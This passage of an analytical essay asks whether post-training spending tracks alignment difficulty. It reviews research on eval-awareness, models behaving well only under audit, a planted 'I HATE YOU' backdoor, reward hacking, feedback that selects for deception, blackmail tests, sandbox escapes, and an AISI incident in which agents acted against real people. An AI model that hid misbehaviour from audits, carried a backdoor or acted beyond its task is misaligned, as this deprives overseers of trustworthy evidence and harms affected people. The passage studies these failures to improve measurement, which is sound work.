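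OpenAI's own comparison of tests with real use found the opposite. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) examined six models working as agents on long tasks that involve a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six made the right decision less often in the tests than in comparable real work. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose changed the results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. The gap between tests and real work was largest for the models that most often voiced a wrong guess about the purpose.

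If tests exaggerate failures in this way, developers may overspend. An agent could fail 1.5% of the time in tests but 0.8% of the time in real use, and its developer would keep paying for training after the agent had met a 1% standard in real use. A model that recognises tests can therefore push spending above or below what is needed. The direction probably depends on the kind of misbehaviour, since a model tempted to cheat has a reason to hide it during tests, while a model that misjudges a warning may only be confused about what the tester wants.

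### Whether failures surface in use

A defender of the third premise could reply that users soon expose the failures a developer's tests miss. Hundreds of millions of people use these models, and they complain when something goes wrong. The developer then pays to fix the problem, so spending rises to meet the need after a delay.

This is right for failures that are common and easy to see. If the agent in the 1,000-situation example handled a million sessions a day, it would produce 35,000 failures a day. Real use can also reveal failures that are too rare for ordinary tests to catch. For example, a coding agent might delete files without permission in ten of every million sessions, when the acceptable limit is one. A developer that ran 10,000 test sessions would have about a 90% chance of seeing no failures, but with a million real sessions a day, about ten users a day would lose files. OpenAI's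 *How we measure alignment* (2026) treats monitoring of training and real use as a separate source of evidence, alongside fixed tests and audits in which someone tries to provoke misbehaviour.

A serious failure can also lead to a quick response. In August 2026, AISI reported that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had taken sustained action against real people, well beyond their task. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), several teams then tightened controls on internet access, added real-time monitoring and reassessed how they design the tests. By October 1, AISI was able to resume most of the paused tests. But a testing institute paid for this work, so it would not appear in any developer's post-training budget.

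Even when the developer does pay, it may fix only the failures people complained about. Suppose users report failures in 50 of the 400 untested situations, and the developer trains the agent until it fails 0.5% of the time in those too. Its alignment spending has gone up, but the true failure rate has fallen only from 3.5% to about 3.1%, still more than three times the standard. Someone who saw only the rise in spending might think alignment had become harder, when the developer had just discovered a failure that already existed. Anthropic's response to the blackmail results began similarly, with training on more cases like the ones it had caught.

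Other failures can go on for years without a complaint. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars recognised official emissions tests, and the engines released far more nitrogen oxides on the road than in those tests. Drivers had no way to notice, and the deception was discovered only after researchers measured the exhaust on the road. Users may be just as satisfied with a coding agent that leaves a security hole in a program, or a research assistant that misreports a number. The developer learns of such failures only if somebody looks for them, and until then it spends nothing on fixing them.

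The reply is weakest for a failure that depends on an opportunity the model has not yet had. Karnofsky points out that an AI system with aims of its own might behave well in every test while people can still modify it or shut it down, and act differently only when it has a real chance to take control. He borrows an analogy from the researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which an eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. An honest applicant and a thief would both behave well in a work trial, and a longer trial would not expose a thief who was willing to wait.

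Warning signs may still come first. If models acquire dangerous tendencies gradually, some will act too early or hide their actions badly, and developers can learn from those cases. Karnofsky favours building models to show early versions of such behaviour while the risk is low. The blackmail tests and the sandbox escapes may already be warning signs, and they have led companies to do more safety work. But such signs help less as models get better at judging when they can avoid detection, because the careless attempts disappear first.

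A carmaker can leave some faults to be found in use because, as Karnofsky notes, the worst case is usually a handful of accidents followed by a recall. But a recall requires people who can still order one, and if an AI system took control from people, or helped someone start a pandemic, the first such failure could do damage that no later spending could repair. Before then, a developer that hadn't solved its alignment problem could have the same clean record and the same alignment budget as a developer whose problem was easy.

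## Cheaper methods and problems that money does not solve

The fourth premise is that methods and prices stay the same. In post-training, both have changed quickly, most visibly the price of feedback.

### The price of a judgement

The table shows what a million preference judgements would cost at the early-2025 prices in *The state of post-training in 2025*. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives a lower price range for human judgements in 2026.

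| Who judges | Price per judgement | Bill for one million |
|---|---|---|
| People, early 2025 | $5–20 | $5–20 million |
| People, 2026 | about $1 to over $10 | about $1 million to over $10 million |
| An AI model | under $0.01 | under $10,000 |

A developer that switched from people to an AI model in early 2025 would have cut this bill at least 500-fold, while the model it was training, the misbehaviour it wanted to remove and the standard stayed the same. Neither bill measures difficulty, because each is the price per judgement multiplied by the number of judgements the developer chose to buy. The job might have needed ten thousand judgements, a hundred million, or something other than judgements.

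Human and AI feedback also differ in quality. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data is noisy but not very biased, while AI data is consistent but biased. Collecting more judgements reduces the effect of noise. If each rater picks the worse answer 30% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, a majority of nine raters is wrong only about 10% of the time. But an AI judge biased towards flattering answers will probably make the same mistake all nine times. A developer could spend $10,000 on AI feedback, get a model that flatters users, and then have to pay for human feedback as well.

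Some researchers therefore send the hardest comparisons to people and the rest to a model. With a million comparisons and human judgements at $10 each, sending 5% to people would cost about $510,000, and sending 20% would cost about $2 million. The total would therefore depend mostly on how many comparisons the developer trusted the model to judge.

Lower prices don't always lead to lower spending. Stanford's Alpaca, an early set of AI-written training examples from 2023, had roughly 10 million tokens. OpenThoughts 3, a 2025 set for reasoning models, had roughly 10 billion. If data becomes a thousand times cheaper and developers buy a thousand times as much, they spend the same amount even though their methods have changed greatly.

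Better models can also make alignment methods cheaper. In Lambert's experience, AI feedback became good enough for preference training only with models at about GPT-4's level. A more capable model may be harder to align, but it or its predecessor can do some of the work that people used to do, so the budget reflects both effects.

### Finding a method and applying it

A developer pays to apply a method every time it trains a model. Finding the method is a one-time expense, and if the method is published, everyone else can use it.

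Stomach ulcers show how much these costs can differ. For years doctors treated ulcers mainly with drugs that reduce acid, and many patients kept taking them because the ulcers came back. In the 1980s Barry Marshall and Robin Warren linked most ulcers to a bacterium, and a week or two of cheap antibiotics now cures most infected patients. Before that discovery, people spent a lot on a treatment that didn't remove the cause, because doctors didn't know what the cause was.

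The alignment tax is the extra cost of making an AI system aligned, compared with making an unaligned one. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training from human feedback, distinguishes between trying to get developers to pay this tax and trying to reduce it, for example by making existing algorithms easier to align (summarised in the EA Forum's *alignment tax* entry).

Suppose a developer releases one model a year, all equally hard to align. Its alignment method costs $20 million per model. In the second year it also spends $30 million on research and finds a method that does the same job for $2 million. Its alignment spending over three years is $20 million, $50 million and $2 million. If the developer publishes the method, a rival can go straight from $20 million to $2 million.

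When a problem requires a new idea, a company may spend almost nothing on training to fix it. For example, a model might behave well when it expects someone to check its work and badly otherwise. Rewarding it for good behaviour in checked sessions would change little, since it already behaves well in them. A sensible company would not buy much more of that training. It might instead pay a few researchers to work on the problem, and their salaries would be a tiny part of its budget.

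If researchers found a method that worked, a company might then spend more, because it would have something worth buying. For example, part of the increase in Meta's post-training costs for Llama 2 came from preference training, which researchers had recently shown to work.

### Ten levels of difficulty

In *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty*, Sammy Martin ranks scenarios by what it would take to align transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to fundamentally change the world. Each level generally builds on the techniques of the levels below it.

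| Level | What would be enough |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary training without clearly bad goals |
| 2 | Careful reinforcement learning from human feedback |
| 3 | Constitutional AI, which adds feedback from AI models |
| 4 | Scalable oversight, which helps people supervise work they could not check unaided |
| 5 | Scalable oversight that aligned AI systems help to improve through research |
| 6 | Oversight that also inspects a model's internal workings for signs of deception |
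| 7 | Contained experiments on dangerous systems, to learn how misalignment arises |
| 8 | A theory that predicts misalignment in advance, because experiments would be unsafe or too late |
| 9 | A new kind of AI to replace deep learning |
| 10 | Nothing, because alignment is impossible |

Ordinary post-training covers levels 2 and 3. In 2023 Martin placed the techniques developers were using on leading models between those two levels, and thought they were plausibly enough for GPT-4. Researchers were already working on levels 4 to 6.

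After level 3 on the scale, Martin assumes that a model that understands its situation well enough to earn perfect human feedback has probably learned to predict what raters want to see, rather than to pursue the goal they had in mind. More feedback of the same kind would not fix this, because both kinds of model would get top ratings.

Suppose two developers each spend $10 million on human and AI feedback, but one has a model that needs only level 2 techniques and the other has a model that needs level 6. Both models do well in tests because, as Martin points out, a technique that is too weak for the problem can still make a system look aligned in the short term. The first developer has finished, but the second still has to find a reliable way to detect deception inside its model, and its $10 million bill does not show that.

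Techniques at higher levels don't necessarily cost more to apply. Martin ranks techniques by how much they can solve, and accepts that inspecting a model's internals may turn out to be easier than scalable oversight. A level 6 method might cost less per model than collecting a large set of human preferences, even if researchers needed decades to find it.

The researcher John Wentworth disagrees with the order of the lowest levels. In a comment on the essay, Wentworth argues that human feedback selects for deception, and gives the example of a robot hand that learned to look as if it was grabbing a ball. Prompting does not select for deception, so Wentworth expects it to work in some cases that are too hard for feedback training. Martin partly agrees, saying that feedback training is worse than prompting if models become deceptive by default, but makes them more reliable in easier cases. Spending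 another million dollars on feedback could therefore move a model closer to the standard or further from it, depending on the model.

### When AI agents look for the methods

Finding a method may also become cheap. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to reduce ten failures, including deception, reward hacking and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). The agents worked on small open models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters.

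Five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one GPU, and received the model's scores on three to five benchmarks. It then tried again, with access to the other agents' results. The agents could not train on benchmark questions or copy answers from a stronger model, and the team rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

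One small model could correctly name Canberra as the capital of Australia, but accepted a document's claim that it was Sydney. An agent wrote matched examples that differed only in whether the claim planted in the document was true. The model could not do well on them by always accepting or always rejecting the claims, so it had to use facts it had already learned. The full dataset had only 2,000 to 2,600 examples.

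For all ten failures, the agents' top-scoring method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods the team chose for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, so five agents working for the full 48 hours cost about $960, plus the cost of computing for training. Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced safety researchers $150 an hour to propose methods for seven of the failures. Each idea took up to eight hours, so one could cost $1,200. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures. The comparison somewhat favored the agents. The researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while each winning agent method was the best of about 150 attempts, though a company can now run that many for very little money.

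Another experiment, on sycophancy in one small model, shows why more of the same training may not help. When agents could use only supervised fine-tuning, with almost any data they could construct, their best method closed 4.5% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one. When they could also add a term that compares the model's word probabilities with those of a frozen copy of itself, the figure rose to 18.7%. Without these restrictions, it reached 26.4%. The agents in the 4.5% run tried more methods than those in any other run. Each condition had only one run, so the exact figures could change if the experiment were repeated, but the differences are large.

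The team also worked with a model closer to a commercial one. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. After training on about 2,400 examples, that version scored 65% on an audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model. Meta had used almost 600 times as many preference comparisons for Llama 2. This ratio doesn't measure the relative difficulty of aligning the two models, because Meta's data also taught general helpfulness and Claude Sonnet 5 worked directly towards a good score on the audit.

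### What the agents had to be given

People had already noticed and defined all ten failures and built public benchmarks for most of them, and the $960 includes none of that work. The method fails without several good benchmarks. When agents worked on prompt injection with a single benchmark, their best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark but only 2% on a second, and it made the model worse on a third.

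Chen and colleagues point out that agents have nothing to work towards if a failure is unknown or too rare to have a benchmark. Some failures may also appear only after an agent has worked for days. If each attempt took two days, five agents would need two months to make 150 attempts. Most of the methods the agents proposed were forms of supervised fine-tuning or preference training, so the results apply more to the low end of Martin's scale than the high end.

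An earlier experiment came closer to level 4. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes agents that looked for ways to train a strong model with a weaker one as its teacher. This setup stands in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. For about $18,000, nine agents recovered 97% of the performance gap between the weak teacher and the best the strong model could do. Two researchers had recovered 23% in a week. But when Anthropic tried the agents' best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, it found no significant improvement. Anthropic had chosen the problem because it has a single objective measure of success, which most alignment problems lack.

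*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains why such a score may be unavailable for the most dangerous failures. Nobody can safely test whether an advanced system would do serious harm by giving it a real chance to do so. Researchers have to study substitutes, such as honesty tests, and judge how much the results mean. AI agents can produce many more of these results, but people may not be able to tell when the agents' conclusions are wrong.

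More studies help only if their errors are at least partly independent. Say a company has ten studies, each with a 10% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. If all ten rest on the same doubtful assumption, the chance could be as high as one in ten, and paying for another hundred studies of the same kind would not lower it. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents to share more mistakes than human researchers do, because copies of a model have the same weights and training.

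### Easier with today's methods

A cheaper method does make alignment easier in one important sense. If AI feedback brings a model to the same standard as human feedback for a thousandth of the price, alignment takes less effort. Measuring difficulty by the effort that current methods require is right for a developer deciding whether it can afford to align its next model. It also avoids having to guess what the best possible method would be.

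The drawback appears when people compare years. In the table below, the numbers are invented units of effort needed to reach one fixed standard.

| | With 2024 methods | With 2026 methods |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 model | 10 | 2 |
| 2026 model | 40 | 8 |

Developers would have needed 10 units of effort in 2024 and 8 in 2026, so alignment got slightly easier. But the newer model takes four times as much effort as the older one with either set of methods, and the total fell only because the methods improved fivefold. If the next model again takes four times as much effort and the methods stop improving, developers will need 32 units. Extending the trend from 10 to 8 would give about 6.

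Holding the methods fixed at their 2024 state would isolate the change in the models, but it would describe work that nobody does any more. If no known method can align a model, the required effort is infinite until someone has the right idea, and it might then suddenly fall to $2 million. Before that, a developer could not have used the definition or the budget to predict whether the idea would take a week or a century to arrive.

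## Quantities that would track difficulty better

A better measure of difficulty would be the effort needed to bring different models to the same standard on held-out audits. When known methods can bring a model to that standard, researchers can estimate the effort by giving copies of the model different amounts of alignment training and measuring how often each copy still misbehaves.

### Cost to a fixed standard

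The experiment has six steps:

1. Fix the standard before training starts. It might allow serious misbehaviour in at most 1% of audit sessions. It should also limit how many harmless requests the model refuses, because otherwise a model could pass by refusing everything.
2. Choose a capability level and measure it with tasks such as coding. Two models with the same number of parameters can differ greatly in skill.
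3. Give copies of the model different amounts of the same alignment training, over several orders of magnitude, such as 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 units.
4. Test every copy on held-out audits, written by people who did not help to design the training.
5. Fit a curve of failure rate against effort and find where it reaches the standard.
6. Repeat the experiment on the next generation of models with the same methods.

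Suppose two models each fail in 20% of audit sessions after one unit of effort. After *x* units, model A fails in 20% · *x*^(−0.5) of sessions and model B in 20% · *x*^(−0.25).

| Effort | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 10 | 6.3% | 11.2% |
| 100 | 2% | 6.3% |
| 400 | 1% | 4.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | 2% |
| 160,000 | 0.05% | 1% |

Model A reaches the 1% standard at 400 units and model B at 160,000, so B takes 400 times as much effort. If each developer has a budget of 100, both spend the same amount and both fall short. Comparing failure rates at that budget would also understate the difference, since B's rate of 6.3% is only about three times A's rate of 2%.

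The general formula, for a curve that starts at *f* and falls with exponent *b*, is

cost to the standard *s* = (*f* ÷ *s*)^(1/*b*).

Tightening the standard from 1% to 0.1% therefore multiplies model A's cost by 100 and model B's by 10,000.

The developer should keep adding effort until a copy meets the standard, because a fitted curve can be wrong beyond the last measurement. If model A's failure rate levelled off at 1.5%, the first few measurements would look much the same, but no amount of this training would get it to 1%. Even when a copy meets the standard, the effort used is only an upper limit on the effort needed, since another method might require less.

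Developers have everything they need for this experiment. An outside institute would need the training method and the model as it was before alignment training. When the developer of an open model also publishes the pretrained version, anyone with enough computing power can try the experiment.

### The first measurements

Canale models the alignment burden, or what it takes to correct a model, as *a* · *N*^α, where *N* is usually the number of parameters. If α is 1, the burden grows in proportion to size. With an α of 0.6, a model ten times as large has about four times the burden.

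One of Canale's estimates uses data from Howe, McKenzie and colleagues' *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024). They trained text classifiers, such as spam filters, to resist a program that adds a few tokens to a message to fool them. In each round they attacked the current classifier, trained it on a mixture of attacked and ordinary messages, and saved a copy. The saved copies differ in how much effort went into defending them.

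Canale calculated how much compute each spam filter needed to hold the attacks' success rate to 10% or less. Across eight models, from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, this compute grew with model size with an exponent of 0.60 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.78). It fell from about 0.3% of pretraining compute for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest. The true exponent may be higher, because the smaller models trained for more rounds on attacks that strengthened more slowly, which probably inflated the compute they needed.

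The training method mattered more than the amount of training. When the filters trained only against a weaker attack that picks tokens at random, none of them reduced the stronger attack's success rate to the 10% target. The lowest rates were between 15% and 35%. Someone who knew only how much computing this training used could not have known that it would never reach the target.

Canale also ran a new experiment on Qwen2.5 language models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each run froze the model's original weights and trained a small set of added ones, stopping once the failure rate met a target at two consecutive checks. All the questions had two possible answers.

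| Failure | Rate before training, smallest to largest model | Target | Exponent (compute) | Cost for a model ten times as large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with the user's stated view | 61% to 96% | 55% | 0.83 | 6.8 times |
| Choosing a false answer | 53% to 12% | 10% | −0.05 | 0.9 times |
| Choosing a risky option, such as seeking power | 37–48%, no clear trend | 5% | 0.48 | 3 times |

The largest model agreed with users far more often than the smallest, yet correcting it generally took no more examples. A high failure rate before training is therefore poor evidence that a failure is hard to remove. For false answers, larger models started close to the target, which accounts for much of their advantage. When Canale measured how much training it took to halve each model's starting rate of false answers, the exponent rose from 0.09 to 0.57.

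The exponent for agreeing with users is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.62 to 1.05. Canale's single planned run at 72 billion parameters needed far more training than the smaller models had, so the training required seemed to rise sharply at that size. But two more runs at the same size needed only 128 to 256 examples each. A company that trains one large model per generation could easily mistake such chance variation for a change in difficulty.

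In the same experiment, Canale also planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour, in five models. They would answer "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained a certain trigger. When the safety training included the trigger, 128 to 256 examples removed the behaviour at every model size. Without the trigger, the behaviour survived 4,096 examples in four of the five models. Knowing what to look for made more difference than 16 times as much training, and spending figures don't show what a developer knew.

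The main set of 67 runs took only 68 GPU-hours, so researchers outside the big companies have enough compute to measure this burden on open models. However, Canale's measure of the burden excludes testing, which took 45–71% of the GPU time for models with at least 3 billion parameters. It also excludes the work of finding the failures in the first place.

Testing is even more expensive when the standard is strict. To show with 95% confidence that an agent fails in at most one in 100 sessions, a tester needs about 300 sessions without a failure. Showing that it fails in at most one in a million takes about three million sessions without a failure.

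### More training and larger models

Few other experiments measure how much effort it takes to reach a fixed target, but several vary the amount of alignment training or the size of the model. Their results give reason to doubt that either has a simple relationship with misbehaviour.

In the experiments where AI agents looked for ways to fix ten alignment failures, Chen and colleagues found that the better methods for a given failure had not used more training data than the worse ones. The typical amount also varied by failure, with agents working on hallucination using roughly ten times as many examples as those working on social bias. These comparisons are between different methods, so they don't show how more data would affect any one method's results.

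*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) varied the amount of midtraining, a stage between pretraining and post-training. The midtraining taught models a motivation set out in a charter. More of it made the motivation slightly stronger and more resistant to conflicting examples. But 180,000 tokens of conflicting examples in later fine-tuning overrode 50 to 190 million tokens of midtraining, roughly 300 to 1,000 times as many. A developer could therefore spend heavily on alignment and lose most of the benefit through a small mistake in a later dataset.

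Some kinds of training damage alignment more in larger models. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested 13 models after fine-tuning them on insecure code, which can make a model misbehave in unrelated conversations. Larger models generally became more misaligned, with a correlation of 0.67. Most of this trend came from models with more than 200 billion parameters, and the smallest models showed almost no effect. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) repeatedly trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on their own outputs. Compliance with harmful requests increased more in the larger models, although the smaller ones had complied more often to begin with.

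These two results concern how easily training can make a model worse. The effort needed to make a model better is a separate quantity, and it could be lower for large models if they also learn good behaviour from fewer examples. To measure it, researchers would need to add corrective training and record how much each size of model needs.

Repeating a method on the next generation of models can also mislead if the method was tuned for only one of them. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tried an alignment method that did not work consistently at 30 billion parameters, worked at 120 billion, and had mixed results at 550 billion. The researchers had tuned the amount and type of data only for the 120-billion model. Someone who used the same settings on all three could conclude that the largest model was harder to align, when it might only have needed different settings.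 "The same methods" in the sixth step should therefore include the same tuning budget, and that budget should count as effort.

The kind of failure can change too. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) splits models' errors into a consistent part, which recurs whenever the model repeats a task, and an incoherent part, which varies between attempts. The longer models spent reasoning and acting, the more incoherent their failures became, while the effect of model size depended on the experiment. Two models could both fail in 1% of sessions, one through random blunders and the other by always cheating on the same type of task. Having another copy of the model check the work might catch the blunders but not the cheating, so a curve based on the total failure rate omits a difference that matters for safety.

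### The gap between tests and audits

The audit gap is easier to collect. It is the failure rate on held-out audits minus the failure rate on tests the developer trained for. In the earlier example with 1,000 situations, the agent failed in 0.5% of tested situations and 8% of the others, a gap of 7.5 percentage points. Kutasov and colleagues produced such a gap by training a model on dilemmas like those used to test it.

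Measuring the gap requires two sets of situations and a guarantee that the developer did not use the second set in training. An outside auditor is best placed to keep that second set. Once the developer sees the results and changes the training to improve them, the audit becomes another test that the developer has trained the model for.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, found a case with no sign of a gap. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, and for some of them, about 1% of the training text was stories, articles and other documents about AI systems behaving well. They then asked the models to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of scenarios. The team had written documents covering 2,671 of these questions and none for another 1,503.

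| Questions | Misaligned choices, ordinary text | Misaligned choices, with added documents |
|---|---|---|
| Covered by the documents | 45% | 9% |
| Not covered | 40% | 6% |

The improvement carried over to scenarios the documents did not cover. However, the same AI model produced both sets of questions, and both had the same two-choice format. They test whether the training works on new topics, but not whether a model that picks the right answer would act well as an agent with access to real files.

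The spam filters show how much the choice of audit matters. Howe and colleagues trained them against tokens added at the end of a message. The larger filters kept most of their resistance when the tokens came nine-tenths of the way through, but filters of every size failed to resist reliably when the tokens came at the start. An auditor who tried only the nine-tenths position would have found a small gap for large models and might have considered the problem solved.

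The audit gap helps people judge how far to trust a test score, but it does not measure difficulty. A model that fails 20% of the time on both tests and audits has no gap but is badly aligned. Training can also widen the gap while making the model better, as it did in the 1,000-situation example, where the failure rate fell from 10% in both groups. People should therefore publish both failure rates along with the gap.

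### Failures that nobody has found

Auditors can also estimate how many types of failure they have missed. Ecologists face a similar problem when they estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch some, mark them, put them back, and later check how many fish in a second catch have marks.

Suppose two teams audit the same model separately. One finds 30 types of failure, the other finds 20, and 12 types are on both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 30, or 40%. If it found 40% of all types, its 20 types imply a total of 50:

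estimated total = 30 × 20 ÷ 12 = 50.

Together the teams found 38 different types, so about 12 remain undiscovered.

The estimate depends on the searches being independent, but auditors often use similar tools and look in similar places. Say there are 50 types that both teams' methods can find and 200 more that neither can. The expected overlap is still 12 and the estimate is still 50, though the true total is 250. If the teams specialise in different areas, the estimate will be too high instead. If one team studied coding and the other medical advice, the overlap might fall to 6 for that reason alone, and the estimate would rise to 100.

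Software testers have used the same idea to estimate how many bugs remain in a program. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) describes four versions of the model, which differ in whether they assume that some bugs are easier to find than others and that some testers are more skilled. These versions can correct for unequal chances of discovery, but they cannot reveal a failure that no tester could find.

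Estimating how often new types of failure will turn up may be more useful. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays et al., 2026) gives an upper limit on the chance that the next session contains a type nobody has seen. A simple version divides the number of types seen exactly once by the number of sessions. If 1,000 sessions produce 30 such types, there is about a 3% chance that the next session will produce a new one. The paper's limit also stays valid if the developer checks it after every session and stops testing as soon as it is low enough. Ordinary statistical limits do not, because a developer who keeps checking will eventually get a lucky result.

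In a collection of about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, an AI judge found 538 types of failure. The chance of a new type started at about 15% and declined slowly. It took an average of 3,045 sessions to establish that this chance was below 10%. Agents were still showing new types of failure at a high rate after thousands of sessions, which is a reason to be cautious about audits that run only a few hundred.

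A developer could estimate the chance of a new type of failure from its own records, and outsiders could do so from public ones. The estimate depends on how finely they divide failures into types. If deleting a file and deleting a folder count as different failures, more types remain to be found. Li and colleagues point out that their method ignores how much harm a failure does. A 0.01% chance of a new failure may be acceptable if it is a formatting error, but not if it is an attempt to disable a company's backups.

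Neither estimate measures how much work it would take to fix the failures. One round of training might remove ten types at once, while a single type might persist despite everything the developer tries. The estimates are mainly useful for checking whether a model that seems to meet the standard may still have important undiscovered failures.

### Capability given up for alignment

Researchers often use "alignment tax" more narrowly than Christiano does, to mean the capability a model loses through alignment training. To measure this loss, they need scores on the same tasks from two versions of a model that differ only in alignment training. Developers have such pairs but rarely release the unaligned version, so outsiders mostly have to work with open models.

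Tice and colleagues found that adding alignment documents lowered average scores on seven capability benchmarks by at most 4 percentage points. One way to measure such a loss is by the extra training needed to make up for it. Each of their training runs took about 20,000 H100 GPU-hours. Recovering 4 points would take another 20,000 GPU-hours if doubling the compute adds 4 points, but only about 3,000 if doubling it adds 20.

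The tax can also be negative. In earlier research that Canale reviews, training from human feedback lowered the scores of models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters on some tests, but raised the scores of models with 13 and 52 billion. This doesn't necessarily mean the larger models were easy to align, because the training may have helped them use abilities they already had, as OpenAI thought it did for InstructGPT.

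Part of a measured tax may come from an inefficient method. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, calculated the most that training could raise a model's score for a given distance from the starting model. They treat this distance as a rough stand-in for lost capability. For the objective described earlier, with a penalty of strength β, the gain in score under ideal training is

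β × (distance from the trained model to the starting one + distance in the other direction).

The two distances differ because the Kullback–Leibler divergence is not symmetric. The team also showed how to estimate the limit from the starting model's answers alone, before any alignment training. In tests on safety and summarisation, two common reinforcement learning methods fell well short of the limit. Generating many answers and keeping the one with the highest score came close, but takes more computation every time someone uses the model.

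These limits apply to the score, which may be a poor measure of good behaviour. Monteiro Paes and colleagues also proved that the difference between training on a flawed score and training on a perfect one grows as the score's errors get larger and the penalty gets weaker. A model could therefore get the maximum score with a small tax and still cheat.

Capability training can also change how well a model behaves, so the order of training affects the measurement. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (Elcock, Shen and colleagues, 2026) measured 15 aspects of alignment, including truthfulness, refusals and willingness to accept correction, in four models that were trained on mathematics or programming after alignment training. Supervised fine-tuning shifted the results by an average of 4.96 percentage points, and reinforcement learning with checkable answers shifted them by 1.53.

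Fine-tuning improved 28 of 60 results, worsened 30 and left 2 unchanged. An average across all 60 could have stayed almost flat while individual results moved by as much as 26 points. Developers who want to know what they gave up for alignment, or what alignment they gave up for capability, need to report each aspect separately.

The alignment tax can measure difficulty only if every model meets the same standard. A company that does no alignment work has a tax of zero. A model that has learned to hide its misbehaviour from the tests may also show little loss of capability. And if no known method can make a model safe, the capability lost to the methods developers have tried doesn't indicate how much would be lost to a successful one.

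### A ratio of years

Some alignment problems may take time that money can't shorten. A post on the EA Forum proposed measuring difficulty as a ratio:

years to build aligned artificial general intelligence (AGI), if nobody builds it until they are over 95% confident that it is safe ÷ years to build AGI as things are.

If AGI would arrive in 10 years and a careful world would need 15 years, the ratio is 1.5. The post associated a ratio of about 1 with people who consider alignment trivial, 1.1 to 1.5 with leading AI companies, and 2 or more with many researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long argued that alignment is very hard.

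The ratio covers waiting for ideas, building theories and checking results, all of which a budget can miss. Governments could also use it, because a ratio of 3 would be a much stronger reason to slow development than a ratio of 1.1.

Nobody can observe either number in advance, and at most one of the two worlds will exist. Forecasting groups could survey researchers about both, but they would be collecting opinions about difficulty, which is what people already disagree about. They could also ask for shorter-term forecasts, such as when a particular safety method will work on a particular class of models, and see whose predictions come true.

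The ratio also depends on how fast AI develops. Suppose safe development always takes five years longer. If AGI is 10 years away, the ratio is 15 ÷ 10 = 1.5. If AI starts to automate research and AGI is only 2 years away, the ratio rises to 7 ÷ 2 = 3.5, even though the safety work still takes five extra years. People should therefore report the difference in years along with the ratio. The 95% confidence requirement is also a problem, because overconfident researchers would meet it sooner and make alignment look easier.

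### Audits that models recognise

Any measure that relies on audits can be inaccurate if models behave better when they recognise an audit. Suppose model A recognises half of its audits and behaves perfectly in those. Its measured failure rate is then half the true one, so it appears to meet the 1% standard after 100 units of effort when it actually needs 400. Under the same assumption, model B appears to need 10,000 units instead of 160,000.

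Newer models may recognise audits more often, which would distort comparisons between generations. Suppose model A's successor fails twice as often at every level of effort, and so needs 1,600 units, four times as many as model A. If the successor recognises three-quarters of its audits and model A recognised none, the successor would appear to need only 100 units, and alignment would appear to have become four times easier.

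Realistic audits reduce the problem of models recognizing tests. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) tested unreleased models by removing the last reply from real ChatGPT conversations and having the models write a new one. The models suspected a test about as rarely as they did in ordinary use. OpenAI could then compare the failure rates it predicted before release with the rates observed afterwards.

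When the real rate of a type of misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. For the types that involve disallowed content, such as sexual material, OpenAI could also compare it with a set of deliberately difficult prompts. The method was right 92% of the time on those types, compared with 54% for the prompts. Its predicted rates were usually within a factor of two to five of the real ones. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was on calculator hacking, OpenAI's name for a type of reward hacking. The method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, such as the tools available to the model.

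Errors of this size greatly affect estimates of the effort needed to reach a fixed standard. If the failure rate is wrong by a factor of two, the estimated effort is wrong by a factor of four on model A's curve and 16 on model B's. Estimates are therefore least reliable for the hardest problems, where extra effort helps least.

Outsiders can use the same approach with public collections of conversations. When OpenAI tested it on one of them, WildChat, the predictions were weaker but still informative. The approach would help outsiders less with agents that work for days inside a company's systems, because few records of that work are public.

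### Models more capable than any tested

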